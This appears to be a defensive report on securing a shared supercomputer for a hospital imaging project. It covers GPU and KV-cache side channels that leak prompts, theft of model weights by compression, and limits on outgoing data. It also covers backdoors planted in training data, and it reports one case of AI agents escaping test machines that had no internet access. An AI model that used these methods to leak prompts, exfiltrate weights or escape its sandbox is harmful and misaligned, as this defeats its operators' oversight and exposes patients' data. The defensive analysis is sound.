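*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an attack on the GH200, a chip that combines a processor and a GPU. The chip counts how often the GPU reads each part of main memory and moves frequently used data into the GPU's own memory. All MIG instances share the counters and the driver software that moves the data, so one tenant's activity delays the moves of another. The researchers used these delays to identify, with up to 94% accuracy, which of 20 language models was running. When they trained their classifier on one provider's machine and used it on another's, accuracy was 72%, compared with 5% for random guessing. An attacker could therefore train a classifier on a rented machine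 before joining the target's cluster.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs. The first reason is fair, since the attack revealed a model's identity and the length of its text but not the text itself. The second reason does not apply, because the attack works without a shared NVLink connection.

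Virtual machines do not necessarily prevent leaks either. Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, used one virtual machine to spy on another that took turns with it on the same GPU. They could tell, with up to 91% accuracy, which websites the second machine's user visited. NVIDIA decided this was not a bug, but said newer GPUs would separate users better.

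### Timing on the links between GPUs

GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange data, in many servers over NVLink. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) repeatedly copied 256 bytes over an NVLink connection that another program was using and timed each copy. Even a 4-byte transfer by the other program could slow the copy by more than 10%. They used the pattern of delays to identify which of 18 programs, ten of them neural networks, was running. On Google's cloud, the best F1 score from timing alone was 97% when the other program used two GPUs and 73% when it used eight.

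NVIDIA's traffic counters made the attack more accurate and also worked between virtual machines. Newer drivers can block ordinary users from reading the counters, but a cloud customer could install an older driver in their own virtual machine. The researchers used GPUs from 2016 and 2017 and did not test the switches that connect GPUs in many newer servers, so their percentages are weak evidence about a machine like RIKYU. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) had already demonstrated another leak between GPUs, besides NVLink, by attacking one GPU's cache from another GPU.

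### Prompts that leak from a model server

On a hosted model platform, a timing leak can reveal the text of a prompt. Before a language model answers, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in the prompt. The server stores them in a *KV cache*. If a later prompt begins with the same tokens, the server reuses the stored numbers and the answer starts sooner. Wu and colleagues point out that the server programs vLLM and SGLang can share this cache among users.

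Suppose a hospital researcher sends a prompt that begins "Summarise the scan of Mr Keller". An attacker with an account on the same platform sends a series of prompts that begin "Summarise the scan of Mr", each followed by a different surname. If one answer starts sooner than the rest, the surname in that prompt is probably the right one, and the attacker can go on to guess the next word.

Guessing one token at a time makes a long text much easier to find. If a model uses 100,000 different tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token sequences. An attacker who can confirm each token separately needs at most a million guesses, and far fewer if another language model suggests likely ones. The attack is harder on servers that reuse only whole blocks of tokens, because the attacker has to guess several at once. The attacker also can't check a guess by repeating it, because each guess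 enters the cache and gets a fast answer the second time whether or not anyone else has sent it.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) tested 17 commercial platforms in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. If the second prompt consistently got a faster response than fresh random letters did, the two accounts shared a cache. Seven platforms, including OpenAI's, shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. At least five made changes after the researchers reported the leak to them. The audit proved that the leak existed, but the researchers were checking for prompts they already knew, which is much easier than guessing a stranger's prompt.

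Other researchers have reconstructed unknown prompts in experiments. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known attack, PROMPTPEEK. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) compares it with two others, EarlyBird and InputSnatch. EarlyBird recognised 99% of cached prompts and wrongly flagged 0.3% of uncached ones. Even this low error rate would produce about three false matches among 1,000 candidate surnames. InputSnatch recovered the exact text in 62% of its medical tests. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) credits all three attacks with 100% success, which is hard to reconcile with InputSnatch's 62%.

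### Architecture, behaviour and weights

Reports of these attacks often speak of "stealing a model", but an attacker can obtain three quite different things.

| What the attacker obtains | What it is good for | What side channels have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Designing a similar model, which still needs training | Identified known models, and sometimes recovered layers |
| Behaviour | Training an imitation on the model's answers | Helped to choose the imitation's design |
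| Weights | Running the model itself | Recovered some from small devices, with physical access |

A model's *architecture* is the number, type and arrangement of its layers. Most of the attacks above identify it by picking the best match from a list of models that the attacker has already measured, which would not include a new design by the imaging team. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), an attack called Leaky DNN instead worked out the types and order of a network's layers from the delays when a shared GPU switched between users.

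A thief can imitate a model's behaviour just by sending it questions. A side channel can help by revealing the model's architecture, because an imitation works better if its architecture resembles the original's. This was one motive for *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), which inferred a network's layers from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, a measurement that a co-tenant with only remote access can't make.

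Weights are much harder to get. None of the attacks above that a co-tenant could run from an ordinary account recovered them. *BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered weights by measuring the electromagnetic radiation of a small GPU made for use outside data centres. *Kraken* (2026) showed that radiation from a desktop GPU, the RTX 4090, also leaks information at a distance when the GPU runs a language model, but it describes extracting a language model's weights this way as unexplored.

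The size of the weights is one reason. Researchers measure how much a leak can carry by having two cooperating programs send each other messages through it, which makes it a *covert channel*. The fastest covert channel in the NVLink experiments carried about 70,600 bits per second. Sending the imaging project's 140 GB of weights at that speed would take 184 days. Song and colleagues reliably achieved 20 bits per second through main memory, and at that speed the weights would take almost 1,800 years. Both figures assume that the sending program can already read the weights and is helping the thief. However, a 256-bit encryption key would take only 13 seconds at 20 bits per second. A malicious program hidden in the team's software could therefore send out a key through a leak that is far too slow for the weights.

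### Getting close to the target, and noise

Researchers carried out these attacks on their own test programs, usually with the attacker and victim already on shared hardware. A real attacker has to arrange this co-location first, which *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) calls essential for attacks through shared parts of a chip.

Suppose the imaging team is running a test on one of the 1,600 GPUs in a machine like RIKYU, and an attacker's job is assigned at random to one of the other 1,599. Three of those are in the same node as the team's GPU, so the chance that the attacker's job shares a node with the test is about 0.19%, which seems too small to worry about.

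But a patient attacker who submits 1,000 jobs has about an 85% chance of running alongside the team's job at least once, provided that the team has a test running each time. If each job lasts six minutes, the total cost is 30,000 yen at RIKYU's prices. If the scheduler shows everyone's jobs, the attacker can see which node the team is using, and some clusters would let the attacker request that node by name. The operator might notice 1,000 very short jobs, but honest users who test many settings of a program produce the same pattern.

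Noise from other users is the second obstacle. Abu Bakar tested the KV-cache leak on a server that other people were using. With only their normal traffic, a cached prompt was faster than an uncached one in 79% of comparisons. When two added programs kept sending requests, this fell to 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Repetition helps the attacker here too. If each comparison is right 63% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority result from nine comparisons is right about 80% of the time, and from 101 comparisons more than 99% of the time. In practice, a burst of traffic can spoil many comparisons in a row, so the attacker would need more. Repetition also requires the victim to keep doing the same thing. A training job repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times, but a prompt about one patient may pass through the server only once. An instruction that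 a team puts at the start of every prompt is therefore easier to steal than the patient's details after it.

A patient attacker can carry out these attacks, but they are often not worth the effort. A rival who wants to learn the imaging team's architecture could instead read its earlier papers or look at its job names. The prompt leak is more worrying because the attacker needs only an account on the platform and may obtain text that is available nowhere else.

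### What the defences cost

Clearing a GPU's main memory between jobs, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory does, takes almost no time. At 1 TB per second, a modest speed for a data-centre GPU, overwriting the 173 GiB on one of RIKYU's GPUs takes about a fifth of a second. Local memory is harder to clear if the manufacturer has not fixed the problem. TechRepublic reports that programmers would have to change every GPU routine that uses local memory and check that the compiler has not removed the change.

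Giving each tenant a whole GPU stops the leaks between MIG instances and between programs that take turns on a GPU, but if a job needs only a seventh of the GPU, the rest sits idle. Leaks through NVLink and main memory remain. Giving each tenant a whole node stops those too, and also limits the damage from kernel flaws.

A cheaper option for main memory is available on some servers that have two memory controllers. The scheduler can put tenants who do not trust each other on different controllers, which reduced the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3 in experiments by Song and colleagues. But each server could then take only two such tenants. The researchers also removed the signal on one machine by switching off the unit that translates memory addresses for the GPUs. That would be a bad trade-off, because the same unit restricts which parts of main memory a GPU can reach.

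Users cannot fix MIG themselves. Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose separate counters for each instance, which NVIDIA would have to build into its chips. Until then, *Behind Bars* suggests renting a second instance and running a program there that triggers barriers at random. This hides the real pattern, but the tenant has to pay for the second instance.

On a model server, separate caches for each user stop strangers from testing guesses against each other's prompts. *Governing the KV Cache* does this by including the user's verified identity in each entry's label, so a stranger's identical prompt doesn't match it. With completely separate caches, the server must process common openings again for every user. The same paper describes boundary salting, which can keep strangers apart while still reusing the work on common openings. Abu Bakar cites tests on a large language model of SafeKV,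 a system that isolates only sensitive entries. Separate caches added about 50% to the wait for the first token, and SafeKV added about 12%. However, SafeKV has to recognise what is sensitive, and a mistake exposes the prompt. A cache for each project is a reasonable compromise on a research platform, because colleagues can share their common openings and outsiders can't test guesses against the project's prompts.

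### What the imaging team should do

The team's main job fills 16 whole nodes, so no co-tenant can run on the same servers and time its caches, NVLink connections or main memory. Its traffic between nodes still shares a network with other jobs. A co-tenant might be able to detect when the team's training steps or checkpoints occur by timing their own messages, but this would reveal little more than a public list of jobs does.

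The one-GPU tests are more exposed. The team can accept the risk if it plans to publish its architecture anyway, but if the design is secret, reserving whole nodes for the tests is worth the 9,000 yen a week.

The hosted model that helps the team write code needs the most care. The team should keep patient details, passwords and unpublished results out of its prompts until the operator confirms in writing that other projects cannot share the model's cache. With the operator's permission, the team could also test for sharing using the method of Gu and colleagues. This would require two people from different projects, each with an account, a long prompt of random letters, and a few hundred timed requests.

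## Copying out data and model weights, and limits on what may leave

Side channels are far too slow for copying the imaging project's weights, so a thief who can read the file will normally try to send it out over the network. *Exfiltration* is moving stolen data out of the machine to a place the attacker controls. Because this is a separate step from gaining access, an operator who missed the stolen account and the kernel flaw can still prevent the theft by blocking the transfer, or by slowing it enough that someone notices in time.

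Some attackers don't need to copy anything out. Someone who wants to know one politician's diagnosis can read it on the screen, and someone who wants to ruin the model only has to change a file. A co-tenant could run the stolen model in their own jobs on the same cluster, though they would lose it when the operator closed their account.

### How long the copying takes

The copying time is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. The 140 GB of weights are 1.12 trillion bits, which take 112 seconds to copy at 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s), a realistic speed for a research centre. They take about 3 hours at 100 megabits per second (Mb/s) and about 13 days at 1 Mb/s.

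| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 Gb/s | At 100 Mb/s | At 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospital images | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| Weights | 140 GB | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 13 days |
| Weights at 4 bits each | 35 GB | 28 seconds | 47 minutes | 3 days |
| List of 10,000 patients | 1 MB | Under 1 millisecond | 0.08 seconds | 8 seconds |

A speed limit on outgoing data helps only if it makes the theft take longer than the operator needs to notice it. The intruder at Fugaku had up to four days before RIKEN closed the machine. In that time, a 1 Mb/s connection can carry 43 GB, less than a third of the weights, and a 100 Mb/s connection can carry 4.3 TB, about twice as much as everything in the table.

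A thief can shorten the copying by compressing the weights first. The team stores each weight in 16 bits, but rounding it to one of 16 values reduces that to 4 bits. Many people run models this way to save memory, usually with little loss of quality. The file shrinks to 35 GB, small enough to copy out within the Fugaku intruder's four days even at 1 Mb/s.

A thief can compress the weights further, because the stolen model doesn't have to work immediately. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight, then retrained it briefly to repair the damage. Its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 2.26 bits per weight and retrained much less, fell from 70.5% to 61.2%.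 It is therefore uncertain how well the imaging model would work after such compression. If it still worked at 1.15 bits per weight, its weights would fit into 10 GB and could be copied out at 1 Mb/s in 22 hours. However, the thief would have to compress the model on the cluster, and the operator might notice the computing time this takes.

The list of patients needs a different defence because it is only 1 MB. It would get out quickly under any speed limit that leaves the cluster usable, and a size limit that allowed ordinary graphs would also allow the list. The operator therefore has to control who can read the list and check the contents of outgoing files.

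At 1 Mb/s, a blackmailer would need half a year to copy out all 2 TB of images, but the speed limit does little to protect an individual patient. If the collection covers 10,000 patients, each accounts for about 200 MB, so a spy who wants one general's scans could copy them out in about 27 minutes.

### Limits at the edge of the cluster

*Egress controls* are rules and mechanisms that limit or review what may leave a machine. The simplest control blocks every connection that a compute node tries to open to the internet, except those to an *allowlist* of approved destinations, such as the servers that supply software libraries. A malicious program hidden in the team's software then can't send the weights to any server its author chooses.

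An allowlist of destinations has gaps. Files can leave through an SSH connection that a user opens from outside, so the operator must limit that route separately. An approved destination may also serve thousands of people. If the team is allowed to upload code to a public hosting site, a thief who controls the team's account can upload files to the thief's own account there.

Operators can slow downloads from the login nodes and require large files to leave through the data transfer nodes. Staff then have only a few machines to watch. They can record who sent which file where, and require a second person's approval for files above a certain size.

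A *volume cap* limits the total amount of data sent out rather than the speed. If the imaging project may send out 1 GB a day, the weights take 140 days to copy out, or ten days if the thief has compressed them to 10 GB. The cap should apply to the whole project rather than to each account, because a thief with eight members' accounts could otherwise send eight times as much. An intruder with root on the file server could still get around a project cap by copying the weights into other projects' folders and sending out a piece from each.

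Monitoring can catch some of what gets through. Staff usually can't read encrypted connections, but they can measure how much data goes where and at what time. Programs that search outgoing files for patients' names catch careless users, but not a thief who encrypts the files first.

Operators should also test these controls. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a way out of test computers that were supposed to have no internet access. Under a standard NIST rule, organisations should prevent exfiltration and run exfiltration tests. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's security levels, includes this rule. A supercomputing centre could put a 140 GB file of random numbers in a test project and ask a colleague to try to get it out.

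### Encryption at rest and who holds the key

*Encryption at rest* means storing files encrypted, so nobody can read them without the key. How much it protects them depends on who holds the key.

| Who holds the key | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's storage system | Someone who steals or buys an old disk | A stolen account, root, a corrupt administrator |
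| The project, in a file on the cluster | A co-tenant who can read only the shared area | Root, a corrupt administrator |
| The project, outside the cluster | Anyone who copies the stored files | Root on a node while the job runs there |

Many storage systems encrypt their disks automatically, so an operator can truthfully advertise that stored data is encrypted. But these systems decrypt a file for anyone with permission to open it, including a thief using a team member's account.

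Even if the hospital keeps the key and supplies it only when a job starts, the key and the readable images must be in the node's memory while the job runs. As part of encrypted computation, Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to keep such keys in a separate component that the host computer cannot read.

A small server at the hospital could release the key automatically so that jobs can start overnight. It would log each request and refuse any made outside the project's booked hours. The hospital should keep a second copy of the key in a safe, because losing the only copy would make the encrypted data permanently unreadable.

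### Limiting the bandwidth around model weights

RAND proposed in 2024 that AI companies keep fewer copies of their weights, and keep them on closely monitored systems. It also recommended work on physically limiting the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, to defend against the most capable states. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the reasoning behind such limits. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they broke in.

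*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends rate limits, quotas and fixed formats for outgoing messages, and reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic. It also proposes that a model server send messages only in response to incoming requests, so that a program on the server couldn't start sending data by itself.

A thief could still hide the weights in the answers. Brown and colleagues calculated how long this would take for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. They assumed that the thief controls 200,000 user accounts, that each receives ten pages of text a day, and that a tenth of the bits carry stolen data. At the resulting 4.8 billion stolen bits a day, copying out the 28.8 trillion bits of weights would take 6,000 days. Compressing the weights 32-fold would reduce this to 188 days.

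Brown and colleagues also assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day. The thief's chance of finishing undetected is then 0.25% (0.999<sup>6,000</sup>) without compression and 83% with it. If each account also received one image a day, the thief could copy out the compressed weights in less than four days. The detection rate is a guess, and it would probably rise with the thief's activity. Still, the calculation shows that a company has to base its limit on a model's compressed size.

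The strictest proposal, a draft by Thiergart and colleagues, would put all computers that handle the weights in a *weight enclave*, a closed network inside one building, with hardware that caps the outgoing data rate. The cap would limit how fast someone could steal the weights, even if nobody noticed the theft. Anything too large to send at that rate would have to leave on encrypted disks that people carry out.

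This works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave, as the draft acknowledges. Operators can shrink the outputs, for example by sending out a language model's answer without its intermediate reasoning. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests letting the strong model answer only short questions from a weaker model outside, which then writes the full text. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible because the sites exchange too much data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could exchange updates on disks once a day.

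The imaging model is hard to protect this way because it is small. Keeping a 10 GB compressed copy inside for 30 days would require a cap of about 31 kilobits per second, or 335 MB a day, which is enough for logs and graphs. But the project shares its outside connection with 4,000 other tenants, so the operator would have to enforce the cap in software, and an intruder who took over the management servers could remove it. A separate group of nodes with its own slow connection would be safer.

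Brown and colleagues also tested a *watermark*, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where someone made a copy. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived a short retraining, though they did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. A watermark could help the team prove that a rival's model was copied from theirs, but it can't prevent the theft.

### Secure research environments

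A *secure research environment* is a closed computer system where approved people analyse sensitive data and only reviewed results leave. In Britain, where these environments are common for health data, they are usually called *trusted research environments*. Over two decades, British researchers have developed a framework for them called the *Five Safes*, which covers much more than the computer system.

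| Safe | What the data's owner asks | In the imaging project |
|---|---|---|
| People | Are the researchers trustworthy and skilled enough? | Eight named members with training |
| Projects | Is this use lawful, ethical and in the public interest? | Approval for reading scans and nothing else |
| Settings | Does the environment prevent unauthorised use? | Isolated nodes without internet access |
| Data | Can we remove details that the project doesn't need? | No names, and no scans of ministers or generals |
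| Outputs | Could the results reveal anything about a patient? | A reviewer checks every file before it leaves |

Reviewing results before they leave addresses the problem that speed limits can't solve. A researcher puts a file in a holding area, and a reviewer from outside the project opens it and decides whether to release it. The reviewer would reject a list of patients. A table with a single 94-year-old who has a rare tumour might also identify someone, so the reviewer would ask the researcher to merge that entry into a larger age group. A determined insider could still photograph the screen or hide data in an innocent-looking graph.

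Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has brought protected data onto some of the world's largest supercomputers. Its computing facility, OLCF, announced a security framework called CITADEL in *NCCS Introduces CITADEL Security Framework* (2021). OLCF's *Citadel User Guide* says the framework was first used for health data from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and now lets approved projects use Frontier, which has more than 37,000 GPUs. Projects with protected data cannot access each other's data, even if both hold health records covered by the same law. Outside assessors have accredited the framework. Their accreditation is good evidence that the required controls exist, but weaker evidence of how well they would work against a skilled thief.

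The British FRIDGE project instead extends an existing secure environment onto a supercomputer. O'Reilly (2026), in *FRIDGE*, describes three steps:

1. The supercomputer's operator isolates a group of nodes from the internet and from the rest of the machine, and hands control of them to the organisation that runs the secure environment.
2. That organisation sets up the nodes as part of its own environment.
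3. It connects the two parts through an encrypted tunnel, and the nodes can communicate with nothing else.

The borrowed nodes formally belong to the existing environment, so the supercomputer's operator doesn't have to join the data-sharing agreements, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *FRIDGE*. DARE UK's *Research Exemplars* describes a follow-on project that is connecting environments at the Turing Institute and King's College London to the AI supercomputers Dawn and Isambard-AI. Its studies cover heart, breast cancer and brain images, so it closely resembles the imaging project. One dataset has 170,000 brain scans from 40,000 patients.

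In February 2026, O'Reilly still listed as open problems how to serve hundreds of projects and what to offer researchers who have no secure environment at home. He also acknowledged that the supercomputer's operator could break the agreement and look inside the borrowed nodes. FRIDGE therefore protects the scans from other tenants and from being copied out by the project's own members, but not from a coerced administrator.

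### Whether a reviewer can clear a trained model

The imaging team eventually wants to take its model out of the secure environment, but a reviewer can't read 70 billion numbers as they would read a table. Patient data might end up in the weights in two ways. A model can memorise some of its training images, and someone who has the weights can then partly reconstruct those images. An insider can hide data in the weights. Changing the last bit of each 16-bit weight barely affects the model, and 70 billion such bits can hold 8.75 GB. The list of 10,000 patients would fit in the last bits of just one in every 8,750 weights.

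Reviewers can round the weights to fewer bits before release, which destroys anything stored in the last bits but not what the model has memorised. To check for memorisation, they can set aside some of the hospital's images before training and later compare the model's performance on those images with its performance on the training images. If it is much more confident about the training images, an outsider could probably work out whose scans the team used. A clean result is weaker evidence, because it covers only the tests the reviewers thought of.

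*Differential privacy* gives a mathematical limit instead. The training program restricts how far one patient's images can change the weights in each step and adds random noise. In its basic form, differential privacy ensures that including or leaving out any one patient changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. The noise makes the model less accurate. The guarantee applies only if the team used the approved program, so the reviewers should run the final training themselves.

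Release decisions will still involve judgement. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*, by Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, describes workshops with researchers, data owners and members of the public to develop a way of assessing a model's risk before release. If the risk is too high, the team can keep the weights inside and let outside doctors send scans to the model. Nobody outside can then examine the weights, but the model's answers could still reveal something about the training data.

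### The engineer who copied Google's secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole documents about the chips and software in the company's AI supercomputers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes the 2024 indictment, which alleged that, starting in May 2022, he copied text into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. According to prosecutors, this evaded Google's *data loss prevention*, software that looks for confidential material leaving the company.

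The evidence at Ding's trial covered more than 2,000 pages, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. At 3,000 characters a page, the text would be about 6 MB, and he copied it over roughly a year, so no realistic volume cap would have stopped him. To stop him, an allowlist would have had to distinguish Google's own cloud accounts from his private one on the same service. Encryption at rest would not have helped, because his job gave him access to the files.

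Google's investigators noticed a later upload in December 2023, but he explained it away, according to Dark Reading's *Google Engineer Steals AI Trade Secrets for Chinese Companies*. The earlier thefts came to light only after he resigned on 26 December. An operator who finds one suspicious upload should therefore check everything else the account has sent, which in this case would have required logs going back 19 months. The best defence would have been to require a person to approve each PDF before it left. That is practical in a secure research environment with eight users, but hardly in a company with thousands of engineers.

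A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing.

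### The alleged theft from Tianjin

An alleged hacker claims to have copied 10 petabytes from the Chinese supercomputing centre in Tianjin, more than a billion times as much data as Ding's 6 MB. According to Yee's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, he reportedly entered through a compromised VPN, a service for remote access, and took six months to copy the data to many different servers. CNN could not verify this, but several experts who examined samples thought they looked genuine. Even if they are, they don't prove the total, which a seller has reason to exaggerate.

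The figure is at least physically plausible, because ten petabytes in six months averages 5 Gb/s, which a large centre's connection can carry. Copying out the imaging project's weights at that rate would take under four minutes.

Spreading the copies over many servers would defeat an alarm that checks each destination separately. With 100 servers, each would receive only 50 Mb/s. Alarms for each client might also have failed. If the thief had divided the data equally and sent a share under the name of each of the centre's roughly 6,000 clients, each share would have been 9 GB a day, which is unremarkable for a supercomputer.

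The centre's total outgoing traffic would still have risen by 5 Gb/s, however the thief divided it, but the rise could be hard to notice if the normal total varies widely. It might be easier to spot the thief reading the files, because hardly any legitimate program opens the files of thousands of unrelated projects. An operator should therefore watch its file servers as well as its outside connection. A firm cap on the data leaving each sensitive project would also have limited the damage, provided that the thief could neither remove the cap nor send the files out under another project's name.

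### The objection that research needs constant transfer

Researchers download new libraries, exchange results with partners abroad and back up their work elsewhere. Supercomputers serve these needs and, according to Madge in *FRIDGE*, differ from secure environments partly in having few controls on incoming and outgoing data. Strict limits could also backfire, because a student who can't send a graph to her supervisor may photograph it or use a private account that nobody monitors.

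Review takes staff time as well. If 100 projects each ask to release five files a week and each check takes 20 minutes, the reviewers need 167 hours a week, or about four full-time posts. A centre that can't pay for those posts will make researchers wait, or its reviewers will start approving files without checking them.

But most of the imaging team's large transfers go into the cluster. The team copies in its 2 TB of images once, and the software libraries never need to leave. The logs and graphs that do leave should fit under a cap of 335 MB a day. The main exception is the 980 GB checkpoint, which the team should back up elsewhere. The operator can let it leave through a data transfer node, provided it is already encrypted and goes only to the hospital's own storage. Someone who stole a team member's account could then send out any number of checkpoints, but only to that storage.

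The same cap would hinder a climate project that produces 50 TB of public results, and it would protect almost nothing because those results are larger than any secret the project has. Operators should set limits for each project, with a closed area for the few that hold patient data or valuable weights, and leave the rest of the machine open. The planned US research resource takes a similar approach, with a separate secure zone.

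## Interference with another project's results

Limits on outgoing data don't stop interference, because a saboteur doesn't need to send any data out. An attacker can stop a project's work by killing jobs or deleting checkpoints. They can slow it down, so that the team misses a deadline or runs out of computing time. Or they can corrupt it silently, so that the job finishes normally but the result is wrong.

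A team notices within hours that a job has stopped and can restart it from a checkpoint. If a job slows down, the team can see that each training step takes longer, even if the cause is unclear. Silent corruption can do more harm than either, because the team may publish the corrupted result and a hospital may act on it.

### Why corrupted training looks normal

Nobody knows in advance how good a new model should be, so a bad one is harder to notice than a faulty payroll program, where somebody gets the wrong salary and complains.

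If an attacker reverses 5% of the yes-or-no answers in the imaging project's test set, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. The model matches 90% of the unaltered answers, which contributes 85.5 percentage points, and its mistakes match some of the reversed answers, which adds 0.5. The team sees no error message, only a slightly lower score than it had hoped for. It might blame the settings or a shortage of scans and give up on a good method.

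Training also crashes when nobody is attacking it. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (Meta's paper, cited in Sleepy (2026), *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”*), or about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, the imaging project's 64 GPUs would have one interruption every 33 days. A small project that crashes every three hours therefore has good reason to look for an unusual cause, whereas that rate might be normal for a very large one.

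### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media said an intern had planted malicious code in the AI training systems of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The posts put the damage at up to $10 million, according to Fortune (2024). ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a training task, the South China Morning Post reported. The company called the claims about more than 8,000 GPUs and losses of $10 million or more seriously exaggerated, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026).

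According to TechNode (2024), the company gave a narrower account, saying the interference affected a research project in its commercialisation technology team in June and July 2024 but not its official projects or other business. In an internal notice that November, quoted by iFeng, the company attributed the interference to anger over how the team allocated its resources.

ByteDance sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan, or $1.1 million (The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024)). The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and ordered Tian to forfeit his wages, according to a ruling that Bloomberg saw. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026.

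Tian and his former colleagues disagree about nearly everything else. In a podcast on 12 October 2026, Tian said he had used a script, written with ChatGPT's help, to stop another intern's program roughly five times in about ten days. He accused that intern of stopping colleagues' jobs and denied touching anyone else's experiments.

Less than 13 hours later, former colleagues published a statement that describes almost five months of sabotage, from March to July 2024. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) found that two of three people who vouch for the statement by name were joint first authors on Goku, the video project that was supposedly the main target. They therefore probably saw the failures themselves, but this doesn't prove who caused each one. The table lists some of the changes that the statement alleges, as Sleepy reports them, and how each would probably have looked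 to the team.

| Alleged change | How it would have looked |
|---|---|
| Random noise in the weights of T5, a language model that another project relied on, with their overall size kept normal | A model that trains badly for no clear reason |
| A fixed starting number for random choices, replaced by the time in nanoseconds | Runs that nobody can repeat exactly |
| Corrections to the weights doubled at each step, while the logs showed normal values | Sudden jumps in the model's error |
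| A small random chance that a process drops out of communication with the others | An unreliable network |

The chance of dropping out at each communication was allegedly between 1 in 262,144 and 1 in 2,097,152. If each of the imaging project's 64 GPUs communicated once a second, the highest chance would break the run about every 68 minutes and the lowest about every nine hours. Engineers usually try to reproduce a problem on a smaller scale, but in a test with two GPUs the lowest chance would cause only about one failure every 12 days, so they would probably conclude that their code was fine.

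According to the statement, the Goku run at first failed every day or two, and later could hardly run for two or three hours at a time. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. The statement also alleges that Tian attended the meetings about the failures and adjusted his code based on what he heard there.

On 30 July a team member happened to notice the altered starting number on one machine. The machine's login records listed only its owner and Tian. The next day, a colleague found files in Tian's directory that seemed to match the failures.

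Barriers between projects would not have prevented this, because the suspect was a member of the team. Even in Tian's version, an intern could halt a colleague's program. In the statement's version, he also had enough administrator rights to replace PyTorch, the software the whole team used for training, and to reset the dates on the changed files. The team could easily have removed those rights from interns. The team also had login records that could have narrowed the search earlier, but apparently nobody checked them while everyone still believed the fault was technical.

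### Tampering through shared datasets, models and packages

Projects on a cluster often load the same files. For example, the operator may keep one copy of a popular dataset for all users, and a student may install Python packages for a whole laboratory. Sharing saves space and time, but anyone who can change a shared copy can interfere with every project that loads it, even without access to those projects' own folders.

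**Datasets** are easy to corrupt in ways that look like ordinary mistakes. Suppose the imaging project has 200,000 scans, and an attacker adds a small white square to the corner of 200 that show tumours and labels them healthy. The model may learn that the square means "healthy", which is called a *backdoor*. It would still do well on normal test scans, but someone could hide a tumour by adding the square to a new scan. A doctor who rechecks 500 scans at random has only a 39% chance of seeing any of the 200, and would need to recheck about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

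Damaged weights and checkpoints can spread from one project to another because many teams start from a published model instead of training from scratch. According to the ByteDance statement, a colleague fixed the T5 problem by downloading the weights again, and nobody suspected sabotage at the time. If the file format allows code, an altered checkpoint can also run commands with the permissions of whoever opens it.

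**Packages and container images** are programs, so a malicious one can do anything its user can, including reading the scans. Names offer little protection, because an image's owner can attach the same name to a different image. A team that loads "training:latest" every morning may therefore get a different image from the one it loaded the day before. The imaging team should keep its own frozen copies of the packages and images it uses, and update them deliberately, not automatically.

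### Flipping bits in GPU memory

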